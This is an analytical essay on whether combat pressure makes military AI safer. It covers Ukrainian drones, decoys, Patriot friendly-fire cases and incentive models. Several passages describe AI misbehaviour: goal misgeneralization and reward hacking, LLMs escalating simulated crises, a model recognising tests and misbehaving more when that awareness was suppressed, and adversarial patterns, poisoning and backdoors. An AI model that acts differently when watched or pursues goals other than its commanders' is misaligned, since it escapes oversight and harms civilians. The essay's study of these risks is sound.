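# AI safety properties that battlefield opponents do not test: civilian harm, escalation and misaligned goals

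## Background: how war puts pressure on military AI

Military AI is software that armed forces use for tasks that would otherwise need human perception or judgement, such as identifying a tank in a video feed, steering a drone, sorting intelligence reports or proposing targets. Armies now use it in combat. The fielding side is the state or force that uses an AI system in war, and the opponent is the enemy force that tries to defeat, deceive or evade that system. Some people expect war to push armies towards safer AI, because the opponent looks for weaknesses and the fielding side then repairs them. Others reply that an opponent looks only for weaknesses it can use, and that much of the harm AI might do in war falls on people who are not the opponent's soldiers.

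### What armies use AI for

Target recognition software finds and classifies objects in images or other sensor data. Ukraine's forces use it on live drone video. According to *Smart weapons*, by Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, the software detects 70 per cent of the enemy equipment in view and takes about 2.2 seconds per piece. Developers train such models on five million labelled battlefield frames. The ministry gives no figure for how often the software marks something that is not a target.

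Drone guidance takes over once an operator has chosen a target. The pilot finds a truck on the screen and flips a switch, and a small onboard computer tracks the truck and flies the drone into it, even if jamming (radio noise that drowns out the control signal) cuts the link. The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law makes such a module, which costs about $50 to $100, according to Kateryna Bondar's March 2025 study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. The ministry counts more than 70 AI systems in use for strikes and wants computer vision on every front-line drone. It states that a human operator makes the final decision on each target, but Kakissis (2026) reported in *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* that President Volodymyr Zelenskyy had warned AI could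 lead battlefield decisions as soon as 2027.

AI also helps staffs far from the front decide what to attack. US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the 2026 war on Iran. According to Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026), they used AI tools to synthesize intelligence, help rank targets and build strike packages, the combinations of forces and weapons for a raid. (The Pentagon is the US Department of Defense, which the present administration calls the Department of War.)

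*Ukraine-NATO AI built to forecast Russia's front-line drone attacks* (Vivdych, 2026) reported that Ukraine and NATO had built a planning model that uses past data and weather to forecast Russian drone attacks on the front line. A second tool, which ranks artillery plans, was in trials in October 2026. Armies also want planning and advice from large language models (LLMs), AI systems that learn from large amounts of text and can then answer questions, plan and act through software. Less public information is available about these uses. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) listed Defense Llama, which the US company Scale AI developed for command staffs, and ChatBIT, from China's People's Liberation Army. According to public data up to 2024, both had only been demonstrated, while Project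 Maven, the Pentagon's command and targeting system, and the Israeli system Lavender were already in service.

### Attack, loss and redesign

Fighting usually changes military AI through the same steps. The opponent jams, hides or deceives. The side using the AI notices because it loses drones, misses targets or wastes ammunition. Its engineers retrain the software or replace the system, and commanders and budget officials then buy more of whatever worked.

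Target recognition is a good example of this because its weak point is well understood. Geert De Cubber of Belgium's military academy explained to RFE/RL, the US-funded broadcaster, that engineers feed the model a very large number of labelled images, and it learns which colours, patterns and textures go with which label. The model can be excellent at recognising vehicles that resemble the training images but fail abruptly on others, a weakness researchers call brittleness. Simmons-Edler and colleagues add that the failure may be caused by a change a person would think irrelevant.

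Both armies in Ukraine exploit brittleness with decoys. An inflatable tank looks enough like the training images to attract a drone, so the attacker wastes a drone and the real tank survives. CSIS found that inflatable tanks and false artillery positions confused both recognition software and human operators, and that Ukrainian engineers responded by frequently retraining their models on recent combat data. A decoy becomes much less useful once it appears in that data. Maurin, who fought at Pokrovsk, accepts this in *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (2026) even though Maurin now runs a company that develops decoys. The paper suggests that a decoy may work only during a "window of first exposure", since a system that has learned from confirmed examples will label a known fake. This is a hypothesis, as Maurin has seen deception work on Russian soldiers but not on software.

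The opponent also keeps changing its decoys. In November 2026, Brüggmann (2026) reported in *Russische Attrappen im Ukraine-Krieg* that China was supplying Russia with more and more inflatable models of military equipment. The same month, Russian troops began parking pickups carrying helmeted mannequins and dummy machine guns along roads in occupied territory. The pro-war channel that reported this admitted it was hard to say how well the dummies worked, according to The Moscow Times' *Россия стала использовать фальшивые позиции с манекенами солдат* (2026).

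Camouflage is meant to cause the other error, in which the model misses a real target. In June 2026, while Ukrainian drones were hitting supply traffic up to 200 kilometres behind the front, Russian trucks appeared in zebra stripes. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, told RFE/RL that a person sees through the disguise easily. But the software would need retraining on thousands of images of striped vehicles, after which the Russians could change the pattern. A truck with swirls instead of stripes had already appeared. Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence technology initiative, said that it was continuously adapting but declined to give specifics, so outsiders don't know whether its engineers have retrained a model on striped trucks.

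Jamming has forced bigger changes, because retraining on images can't restore a lost radio link. The US manufacturer Skydio designed its X2 drone to American military requirements of the early 2010s, with fixed radio frequencies. Russian jamming cut its communications and range, and Ukrainian soldiers came to think poorly of it. Skydio's staff visited Ukraine more than 30 times between 2022 and 2024, and the X2's successor, the X10D, resists jamming and navigates without satellite signals. Ukrainian firms instead worked on guidance for the final approach, which locks on from beyond the jammer's reach. CSIS put the share of successful strikes at 10 to 20 per cent without such guidance and 70 to 80 per cent with it. Its study relied on interviews with Ukrainian officials and with manufacturers, some of whom sell the product, and it counted any hit within a "reasonable radius" as a success,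 which is a looser standard than hitting a chosen point. Russia has also redesigned its Geran attack drones. Murdoch (2026) reported in *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery* that they can now compare the ground below with stored images, which makes them less dependent on the satellite signals that Ukraine jams.

A military can also respond to a deception without getting better at detecting it. Russia mixes unarmed drones into its air raids, each with a lens that gives it roughly the radar signature of an armed one. The decoys cost less than $10,000 each, while a Western interceptor missile costs from several hundred thousand to several million dollars. Maurin attributes Ukraine's cheaper interceptors, including a $2,500 drone, to that difference in cost. Cheap interceptors make it affordable to shoot down decoys, so radar operators may go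 on mistaking them for armed drones.

The pace of adaptation varies. Zvook, a Ukrainian network of microphones that identifies aircraft by their sound, needs about a week to collect enough recordings of a new drone, and its engineers then update every sensor remotely. Skydio's redesign took most of two years. People made the changes in both cases. A drone that hits a rubber decoy tank doesn't learn from the mistake, and the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* likewise describes drone software that still depends on people to modify and train it for new conditions. An error therefore changes the next version only if someone notices it, cares about it and can act on it.

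Militaries decide which designs spread by choosing which ones to buy. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, after target recognition had proved useful in combat. These were a small fraction of the nearly two million drones it contracted for that year, but the defence ministry now wants every drone at the front to be AI-enhanced. Mykhailo Fedorov, the defence minister, told the New York Times that "we must outperform Russia in every technological cycle" (quoted in DroneXL, 2026).

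### Terms

*Selection pressure* is whatever leads people to keep, copy and fund some systems and to change or drop others. For example, restaurants beside a famous cathedral are under selection pressure to please people who will visit only once, so their food is often poor.

A *safety property* is a feature of a system that prevents a particular kind of harm. A system can have one safety property and lack another. For example, a drone may distinguish civilians from fighters very well and still crash when its signals are jammed. *Robustness* means continuing to work when conditions change or someone interferes on purpose. It is the safety property that the fighting in Ukraine has most visibly affected.

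An *exploitable failure* is a fault that an opponent can find, trigger and gain from. A burglar can exploit a window that will not latch, but gains nothing from a boiler that leaks carbon monoxide, even though the leak may kill the whole household.

*Complementarity* is the case in which making a system safer also makes it more effective. If a drone that can tell a tank from a tractor wastes fewer warheads on tractors, both farmers and the army that owns the drone benefit. An *externality* is a harm that falls on someone other than the party whose choice caused it. In war, externalities fall on *third parties*, those harmed who belong to neither the fielding side nor the opponent's forces, above all civilians and other states. The striped Russian trucks, for example, shared the road with civilian traffic. De Cubber remarked that a model that has learned to find military buses must not mistake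 school buses for them, and an enemy who repaints trucks does not test whether the model makes that mistake.

*Alignment* is the degree to which an AI system pursues the objectives its developers and users intend. A skilled taxi driver with the wrong address is misaligned with the passenger, and driving faster makes the problem worse. *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), distinguishes misalignment from ordinary unreliability because greater capability tends to fix unreliability but can make a misaligned system more dangerous.

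In *goal misgeneralization*, an AI system learns a goal that matches the intended one in training but departs from it in new conditions. This can happen even when the training signal is correct, if training never includes situations where the two goals call for different behavior. Similarly, someone who finds the stadium every Saturday by following the crowd in red scarves will end up at the railway station when the team plays away. CNAS suggests that a military system might in this way learn to win engagements with no regard for whether it widens the war. *Reward hacking* is a different failure, in which a system scores well on the measure used in training or testing without doing the intended task, because the measure can be satisfied by a shortcut.

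### Three kinds of escalation

Escalation is an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict. It is deliberate when a government intends that increase, for instance when it bombs a capital it had so far spared. It is inadvertent when someone acts deliberately without realizing that the enemy will see the act as escalation, as when a commander orders a strike on a radar station, unaware that the enemy also relies on it for warning of a nuclear attack. It is accidental when nobody intended the act itself, as when a missile strays across a border.

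AI can contribute to any of these kinds of escalation. Simmons-Edler and colleagues imagine an armed system on a tense border that mistakes warning shots for an attack. If it returns fire when its commanders did not intend it to, the escalation is accidental. If it only recommends returning fire, and an officer agrees without understanding how the neighbouring state will interpret it, the escalation is inadvertent. A planning model can contribute to deliberate escalation without malfunctioning, by suggesting the heavier strike a leader was already looking for.

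Combat has made drones harder to jam, but there is disagreement about which other safety properties the cycle of attack, loss and redesign improves, which it leaves unchanged, and which it makes worse. One view is that war favors safe AI, because systems that misfire, misidentify targets or disobey lose battles. A narrower view is that an enemy forces corrections only to the failures it can exploit, so harm to third parties and wrongly learned goals can persist through any amount of fighting. The most pessimistic view is that military competition favors unsafe traits, such as speed gained by removing human checks, and so makes some safety properties worse.

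## The view that war rewards safe AI

The optimistic view starts from the fact that an army suffers when its own weapons misbehave. If a missile battery fires on friendly aircraft, its own side loses pilots, so commanders have a reason to demand a better battery even if they never think about safety as such.

### Why soldiers want reliable weapons

Michael Horowitz, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, has made this argument repeatedly. Under President Biden he oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote Directive 3000.09, the department's policy on autonomous weapons (those that can select and attack targets without further human input once a person has activated them). In an interview with Schneider, *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, he said that "nobody wants their weapons to work more than militaries". He argued that an unsafe weapon is by definition a bad one, and that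 the soldiers who depend on it may die if it fails. For the same reason, he isn't very worried about a rogue American drone swarm. Militaries are conservative about weapons, and an accountable person would still have to activate the swarm.

Horowitz extends this claim of complementarity to civilians. Second World War bombers destroyed whole areas to hit one target, whereas guided weapons need far less explosive, which generally makes civilian deaths less likely. He thinks AI is the better weapon if it hits a chosen target more reliably than an exhausted 18-year-old and a person remains responsible for using it. However, accuracy protects people near a correctly chosen target, not people the software has mistaken for targets.

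The directive formalizes the preference for reliable weapons by having senior officials review some kinds of autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding (Horowitz, 2025, *Autonomous Weapon Systems*). They check that the weapon works as intended and that commanders can use it lawfully. Horowitz thinks any weapon should meet these requirements, and expects the review to make soldiers more willing to use the weapons that pass.

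Some people who want tighter rules also appeal to military advantage. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) calls on Congress to require a minimum of human involvement in decisions to kill, arguing that military effectiveness depends on it. An army most needs autonomy when its communications fail, but that is also when current models are most fragile and operators are most inclined to defer to them. Simmons-Edler and colleagues likewise count unexpected escalation and poor reliability in unfamiliar settings as threats to military effectiveness. These writers agree with Horowitz that unreliable AI hurts the side that fields it, but since they ask for legislation, they evidently doubt that armies will act on this unless required to.

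### Combat as a test

In war, an opponent looks for conditions that the designers of laboratory tests missed. For example, Russian jamming in Ukraine drastically reduced the effectiveness of Western precision munitions that rely on satellite signals, according to War on the Rocks. The opponent also keeps trying after the first attempt fails, and a commander can't postpone the result or make the test easier.

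War also exposes rare faults because systems are used so often. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, reviewed how the Patriot air defence system performed in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Coalition aircraft flew 41,000 missions in an area with about 60 Patriot units, so the units had potentially millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft. At that scale, even a very unlikely fault can kill someone, though it might never appear in a trial with a few dozen flights.

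### Trust as a limit on use

CNAS bases its case on what armies will allow AI to do. Until recently, the main limit on using models was that they weren't capable enough to analyse complex intelligence or plan operations. CNAS expects trust to become the main limit as models improve. A planning system is more useful if it connects to command systems, and a cyber operations system is more useful with direct access to the internet. But a prudent organisation won't grant that access unless it trusts the system to behave as intended, so two armies with equally capable models might get very different value from them. CNAS concludes that whoever can deploy systems they can rely on will have the "decisive edge".

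This is a prediction, and the Pentagon's January 2026 strategy emphasizes speed instead. It accepts that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

The trust argument also requires soldiers to trust a system about as much as it deserves. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz explains that people tend to trust a new technology too much at first and then, especially after accidents, too little. Only experience brings their trust into line with how well it works. Too little trust can weaken an army. Leading Union generals in the American Civil War preferred familiar muzzle-loading rifles although better designs were ready, and their army probably fought worse as a result. But too much trust is the greater problem for the optimistic view, because an army that wrongly believes its system is reliable sees no need to repair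 it.

### The Patriot failures of 1991 and 2003

Patriot tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and fires interceptors at them. In both wars, its software followed rules that engineers had written, unlike AI that learns from data. But the weapon was highly automated, its errors killed people on the side that used it, and investigators have described in detail how the US Army responded.

On 25 February 1991 an Iraqi Scud missile hit a barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. The Patriot battery that should have engaged it never fired. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the US Congress's audit office, traced the failure to the system's clock. After detecting a possible Scud, Patriot calculates a region of sky where the missile should appear next and ignores everything outside it. That calculation uses the time, which the clock counted in tenths of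 a second. The computer couldn't convert the count into seconds exactly, and lost about one ten-millionth of a second per tick. After about 20 hours, the accumulated error was large enough for the search region to miss an incoming Scud. After 100 hours, or 3.6 million ticks, the error came to a third of a second and had moved the region by 687 metres.

Patriot's designers had expected it to fight Soviet aircraft in Europe, moving often and running for a few hours at a time. In Saudi Arabia it stayed in one place for days. Restarting it took 60 to 90 seconds and would have reset its internal clock.

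The Army already knew about the problem. Israeli commanders had attached data recorders to their Patriots, which American commanders had declined to do because they feared it would shut the system down. The Israeli data reached the Patriot project office on 11 February, and engineers had corrected the software by 16 February. But officials assumed that nobody ran a battery long enough for the system to fail, and on 21 February they sent a warning about "very long run times" without giving a number. The new software reached Dhahran the day after the attack.

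The Patriot case partly supports the optimists. The Army had a strong motive to fix the system and changed its software six times during the conflict. It later ran an endurance test to look for other faults that might appear when the system ran for a long time. However, the Army learned of the clock error from an ally's data recorders, and nothing in GAO's account suggests that Iraq knew of it. The correction was also finished before anyone died at Dhahran, so the failures were in delivering it and in warning crews.

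In 2003 Patriot units engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none of those missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. But American Patriots shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. Hawley's *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007) calculates that these were two of the 11 engagements by American units, or 18 per cent. The system had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radar, and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile.

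The second shootdown happened after commanders had added a safeguard. Hawley (2017) recounts in *Patriot Wars* that they had put the launchers on standby so that a battery could stay in automatic mode without firing. Radar interference then produced a false missile track. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only for crews to prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. With no ballistic missile to hit, the interceptor's seeker found the F/A-18.

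Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, had warned the Army in 1992 about relying on automatic mode. Tests had also shown that Patriot could misclassify what it tracked, and developers hadn't fully addressed the problem. The radio system meant to identify friendly aircraft had performed poorly in many training exercises, and the Defense Science Board was puzzled that this had never led to a "robust fix". The Army had also drawn the wrong lesson from Patriot's apparent success against Scuds in the 1991 Gulf War. It became complacent, reduced its crews' training and experience, and taught them to trust the system without question.

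After the 2003 deaths, the Air Force, which controlled Patriot operations, stopped units from firing without specific permission, even in self-defence. A ballistic missile often arrives before anyone can get permission, so in Hawley's view the decision took Patriot "out of the fight". It launched nothing more in that phase of the war, and similar restrictions were still in force in 2017. This is good evidence that trust limits use, because a system that had performed very well against missiles lost much of its value after two errors.

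The Army also developed a software update for Patriot to address many of the problems seen in Iraq, and added more oversight to firing decisions. Instructors began to use cases like those of 2003 and to teach trainees how to question the system's classifications. But Hawley found that the Army had not substantially lengthened training, and that crews still moved to other jobs before becoming fully proficient. Errors like those of 2003 still occurred in tests of new software, particularly when a test departed from its script.

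CNAS says incidents like these drove decades of investment in testing, and it considers that testing reasonably effective for conventional software. Testing for AI is less developed. The Pentagon lacks standardised, enforceable safety benchmarks for AI, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking*.

Armies also still shoot down their own side's aircraft. Toropin (2026) reported in *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* that an American aircraft had brought down a US F-16 on 4 December 2026. Kuwaiti air defences had shot down three American F-15Es that March, and a US cruiser had shot down an F/A-18 in December 2024. Toropin doesn't attribute any of these errors to AI, but they suggest that even a very strong incentive to avoid a failure won't eliminate it, though the incentive may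 make it rarer.

### From reliability to control

The argument so far covers failures that hurt the side using the AI, but Horowitz's answer to a question about unlawful orders suggests how it might cover others. Schneider asked what legal limits are worth if a defence secretary tells commanders to kill everyone aboard a boat. Horowitz replied that this was "not an AI issue" but a question of whether the Pentagon follows the law. He said it might be a reason to refuse to work with the Pentagon at all, but it wouldn't show whether autonomous weapons are good or bad.

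One could develop this into the claim that a single property, controllability, would take care of civilian harm, escalation and wrongly learned goals together. A system is controllable if it reliably does what its commander intends and stops when told to. The argument has four steps:

1. An army loses battles and soldiers when its systems depart from what commanders intend, so it keeps and buys the systems that don't.
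2. A commander who wants to spare civilians or contain a crisis can include those limits in the order.
3. A controllable system respects the limits, as it does the rest of the order.
4. A system that has learned the wrong goal isn't controllable, so the army will repair or reject it.

If every step holds, a human commander ordered or accepted any avoidable harm that remains. The remedy would then lie in law and politics. Step 2 protects people only if commanders want the limits. Steps 3 and 4 assume that a system that obeys in tests will also obey in untested situations.

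### Whether commanders want the limits

The evidence that leaders want control is strongest for nuclear weapons. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that no government is likely to let a machine decide on a launch, because political leaders trust their own judgement and wouldn't give up the most important decision they could face. An elected leader who proposed handing it over would face public outrage, and an authoritarian leader would be even less willing to share power. In China the authority to launch belongs to the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also leads the Communist Party.

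The commentary adds that militaries have little use for AI in nuclear decisions. AI helps them find and strike large numbers of moving targets, but planners usually choose nuclear targets in advance. It cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from China's military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. American and Chinese leaders have also pledged to keep humans in control of the decision to launch.

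Horowitz agrees that leaders want to keep their options open in a crisis, but he expects some states to be more tempted than others. A government that fears losing its nuclear forces in a first strike may accept a less reliable system if it makes retaliation more certain. He suggests North Korea and perhaps Pakistan as examples, and notes Russia's interest in uncrewed nuclear-armed submarines and bombers.

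However, a leader who insists on personally deciding whether to launch nuclear weapons can still choose to escalate. The AI Frontiers commentary predicts that AI will make that choice more likely, in part because AI-enabled hypersonic weapons could leave leaders only a few minutes to respond to an attack. A government's refusal to automate nuclear launch is also weak evidence of how much risk to civilians its commanders will accept in an ordinary air strike.

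The incentive to insist on reliable AI may also weaken higher up the chain of command. Soldiers may die if their weapons fail, but a minister who follows bad advice from an AI system is usually far from the fighting. Horowitz told Schneider that the training, procedures and incentives that apply to soldiers in the field don't necessarily apply to senior leaders. He worries more about those leaders trusting AI tools too much than about autonomous weapons.

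### Whether obedience carries over

Several wargame studies have found that large language models escalate simulated crises, sometimes to nuclear war. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DoD's AI Balancing Act* (2025) objects that such studies use off-the-shelf models without adjusting their configuration, training or deployment, and that responsible military use would look quite different. If so, the results may show only how models behave when nobody has tried to restrain them. The article warns that excessive alarm could delay adoption and give less scrupulous competitors an advantage.

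Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, tested how much simple adjustments could reduce a model's escalation. The two Council researchers used an existing wargame in which one model plays eight countries over 14 simulated days. Each action has an escalation score, from -2 for moves such as starting peace negotiations to 60 for nuclear escalation. They chose Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, because they expected it to be hard to restrain.

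The average score was 6.37 with the original prompt and settings. Elbaum and Panter then added fewer than 50 words telling the model to write down de-escalation strategies before it acted. This lowered the average by 57 per cent, to 2.76, and eliminated nuclear actions. Making the model's output less random lowered the score by 48 per cent. Adding a short summary of research on escalation lowered it by only 8 per cent, so telling the model to consider restraint helped much more than telling it how crises escalate.

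This is some evidence for step 3, since a user who wanted restraint got more of it by asking. But the researchers ran each version only ten times, with one model and one starting scenario. The crises still escalated, and the average score on the last day was 6.5 with the de-escalation prompt and 11.1 without it. Rivera and colleagues (2024), who designed the original game, had also varied the prompt in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, for example by removing the countries' goals, and saw no statistically significant change in how often GPT-4 chose violent or nuclear actions.

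Elbaum and Panter also didn't measure whether the simulated countries achieved their objectives. This matters for the claim that safety and effectiveness go together. A model might avoid war by conceding whatever the other side demands, and few commanders would want a model that did this.

A wargame is also a test, and a model may behave differently outside it. Goal misgeneralization can stay hidden in tests that resemble training, and some models can recognise a test. CNAS reports that in some of Anthropic's alignment evaluations in 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 indicated over 80 per cent of the time that it might be undergoing a test, compared with less than 10 per cent for its predecessor. The model misbehaved more when Anthropic suppressed the parts of it associated with this awareness. IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems* warns that software which advises commanders may pursue objectives other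 than theirs even if nobody has tampered with it.

An order may also fail to convey what the commander intends. Patriot had no goals of its own, and engineers could inspect the rules it followed. But in 2003 an officer's order to bring the launchers to "ready" still brought down the F/A-18, because he didn't know, or had forgotten, that the batteries were in automatic mode.

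## The view that an enemy corrects only the failures it can exploit

Some people accept that combat makes weapons harder to jam and fool but doubt that it makes them safer in general, because an enemy spends its effort on faults that help it win. The US Army had strong reason to change the Patriot missile system after it killed coalition aircrew in 2003, but an army has less reason to repair a system whose errors kill strangers.

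This view implies that fighting corrects a failure only if four conditions hold: the opponent can trigger or find the failure, the opponent can gain from it, the side using the system suffers a loss as a result, and that side notices the loss and traces it to the system in time to change the system. A failure that doesn't meet all four could last through a long war.

### The four conditions

Opponents can find failures without access to the software. In 2017, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology 3D-printed a turtle that Google's image classifier labelled a rifle with about 90 per cent certainty, whichever way they turned it. *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?* (Kwik, 2024) discusses such adversarial inputs, which are patterns designed to make a model misclassify an object. An enemy could put such a pattern on a truck or a uniform. Poisoning, in which the enemy tampers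 with the training data, takes more access, but developers who gather images from the internet may collect tampered ones themselves.

Wreckage can also help an enemy find failures to exploit. Katola (2026) reported in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* that Ukrainian investigators found the drone's object-recognition software unencrypted and readable. That should help Ukrainian soldiers hide their vehicles from similar drones. But Euromaidan Press filed the story under strikes on civilians, and Ukraine's ability to read the code gives Russia no reason to make the drone safer for civilians.

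The enemy must also gain something from the failure. Kwik, a legal scholar, describes several ways an enemy might benefit from an AI system's errors. The system might fire on its own side, or mistake enemy soldiers for civilians and leave them alone. It might waste shots, in which case the enemy doesn't care whether they hit a bus or a tree. During the Second World War, false intelligence from Britain led Germany to bomb civilian neighbourhoods by mistake, and Kwik presumes that Britain only wanted to draw the bombs away from military targets. An enemy might even want civilians to die, if their deaths would turn the public against the war. Or the enemy might make the system so inaccurate that commanders withdraw it.

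For a failure to be corrected, its consequences have to reach the side that fields the weapon. The philosopher Peter Asaro told the Future of Life Institute that the US military could sue a supplier for a bad product, but said of people wrongly targeted, "You don't really have liability in war." As Crootof (2022) explains more precisely in *War Torts*, states must make reparations for unlawful acts and courts can try war criminals, but nobody is liable for civilian harm that was lawful and unintended, however many people it affects. Crootof proposes making states pay for that harm too, so that they have a reason to reduce it.

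An army can correct a failure in a system it uses only if someone notices the failure and identifies its cause. Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that inadequate validation and too much trust in a system's output make failures harder to detect once the system is in use. Even when an army knows that it has killed civilians, it may misjudge the cause. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), a paper on responsibility for civilian deaths, argues that incidents judged to be accidents are often systemic failures. An army that treats such deaths as accidents has no reason to examine the software.

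### Six failures

The table applies the test to six failures. The answers are judgements about typical cases.

| Failure | Can the opponent find or trigger it? | Does the opponent gain? | Does the fielding side pay? | Does the fielding side notice and find the cause in time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jamming cuts a drone's radio link | Yes | Yes, the attack fails | Yes, in lost drones and missed targets | Usually |
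| Decoys draw fire | Yes | Yes, real equipment survives | Yes, in wasted weapons | Usually, once someone checks what the drone hit |
| The system fires on its own troops | Sometimes, but it also happens without the enemy | Yes | Yes, heavily | Usually notices, though the cause may take longer to find |
| The system mistakes civilians for fighters | Sometimes | Sometimes, from wasted shots or public anger | It depends on politics, law and the price of a shot | Often not, especially if it records the dead as fighters |
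| The system gives escalatory advice | Sometimes, by provoking a crisis | Rarely, since both sides may lose | Possibly a great deal, but late | Rarely, since crises are few and have many causes |
| The system has learned a wrong long-run goal | Only if fighting creates a situation in which the two goals differ | Only if the difference helps it win | Perhaps nothing while the system is winning | Rarely, since the system may look successful |

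The fighting in Ukraine has shown that enemies can exploit weaknesses to jamming and decoys, so those failures fit this view. Friendly fire shows that the view is too strict, because heavy losses can prompt a repair whether or not an enemy had anything to do with them. The US Army changed its Patriot missile system after friendly fire failures that Iraq had apparently neither caused nor knowingly exploited. Kwik observes that an enemy who wanted an army's systems to attack each other would probably have to plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger that leaves the system working normally until the enemy uses it. Without one, the army would soon notice that its systems tended to destroy each other.

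Under a fairer version of the objection, a failure would be corrected only if the side fielding the system suffered from it and noticed it, whether or not the opponent found and profited from it. Misidentified civilians, escalatory advice and wrong goals still meet those two conditions poorly.

Civilian harm is the least settled of the three, because an enemy can sometimes exploit it. Kwik imagines an enemy at a market handing out bags printed with a pattern that fools an automated gun turret into shooting villagers. The outcry might force the army to retire a whole fleet of otherwise working turrets. But the trick succeeds only if outcry over civilian deaths matters to the army that caused them.

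An army can also respond to exploitation by removing a safeguard. In another of Kwik's examples, a system cancels a strike when it detects too many civilians near the target, and the enemy uses an adversarial pattern to make it register dozens of civilians who aren't there. The army could improve the system's detection of real civilians, or it could raise the number of civilians needed to cancel a strike. Raising the number takes no new training data and defeats the trick just as well.

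Opponents are less likely to expose an AI system's tendency to give escalatory advice because they have few reasons to provoke it. A government might want to bait a rival into an overreaction that drives away the rival's allies, but it would risk a larger war against itself. Engineers can test a drone against jamming a thousand times, but a serious crisis between two particular states may happen once in a decade, and officials will then argue about whether the software, the minister or the other side made it worse.

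Even the ordinary remedy of improving the system may not fix wrongly learned goals, since a more capable system may only get better at finding the wrong targets. CNAS offers a good counterargument, that enemies who try to disrupt a system put it in unfamiliar situations, which may reveal a hidden misalignment. This makes a wrong goal more likely to affect behaviour at some point, but it doesn't ensure that the behaviour will hurt the army or that anyone will recognise it as more than an odd mistake.

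### Why effort moves to what is measured

An army that knows about all six failures still has to decide which ones its engineers and soldiers will work on. Holmstrom and Milgrom developed the standard economic model of this kind of problem in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). In one of their examples, a teacher is supposed to teach both basic skills, which exams measure, and curiosity and creative thinking, which exams don't measure. If the school pays for exam results, the teacher may work harder overall but spend less time on creative thinking.

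In the model, a principal (the school) wants an agent (the teacher) to do two tasks. The principal can measure only the first, and imperfectly, so it pays a fixed wage plus a reward for measured performance. The agent chooses how much effort to put into each task, and effort has a private cost. The agent works on the measured task until a little more effort would cost as much as the reward it brings. The unmeasured task earns nothing, so the agent works on it only as far as doing so is costless or pleasant. Raising the reward then changes the two efforts together:

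change in unmeasured effort = −(C₁₂ / C₂₂) × change in measured effort

C₂₂ is how much each extra unit of effort on the unmeasured task raises the cost of the next unit, and is always positive. C₁₂ is how much each extra unit of effort on the measured task raises that same cost. If both tasks draw on the same limited hours, C₁₂ is positive, and a stronger reward for the measured task reduces effort on the unmeasured one. If C₁₂ is half of C₂₂, for instance, the agent puts one unit less effort into the unmeasured task for every two units that the reward adds to the measured task.

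A sensible principal takes this into account. If B₁ and B₂ are the benefits to the principal of a little more effort on each task, the best reward is

reward = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

The numerator is the benefit of more measured work minus the value of the unmeasured work it displaces. A greater dislike of risk (r) or a noisier measurement (σ²) raises the denominator and so lowers the reward. C₁₁ is the counterpart of C₂₂ for the measured task. If the displaced work is valuable enough, the best reward is zero or negative. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove a special case about a builder who divides attention between finishing on time, which the homeowner can measure, and working carefully, which the homeowner can't. If the job is worthless without care, and an hour on one task is an hour lost to the other, the homeowner should pay a fixed wage with no bonus for speed.

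Ukraine's drone programme has a reward of this type. Units submit video of their hits, specialists verify them, and the units spend the resulting points on drones and other equipment in an online market. They ordered $1 billion of equipment in the market's first year. The Defence Ministry publishes a ranking of units by points. *Ukraine offers fivefold reward points to military units for downing jet drones* (Laichter, 2026) reports that the ministry also changes the point values as the enemy changes tactics. In September 2025 it doubled the points for hitting Russian soldiers because Russia was relying more on small infantry groups. In April 2026 it made a drone operator worth twice as many points as an infantryman, and on 4 December it made a jet-powered attack drone worth five times as many as the ordinary propeller type.

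The same records influence what engineers build. Averre (2026) reported in *Ukraine kept its battlefield receipts for allied cashback* that verified drone hits rose from about 105,800 in January 2026 to 257,264 in October, and that manufacturers use the results to adjust their designs. The footage also supplies most of the labelled images on which Ukraine trains its recognition software. The subjects Averre mentions are all military: tanks, artillery, infantry, air defences and Russian drones.

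This doesn't show that Ukrainian units neglect civilians. Specialists review the video before they award points, which should make it hard to pass off a farmer as a soldier. But neither account mentions points for calling off a strike because a civilian was nearby. If the crew could have used that time to find another target, it ends up with fewer points for calling off the strike, so its restraint has to come from orders, law or conscience.

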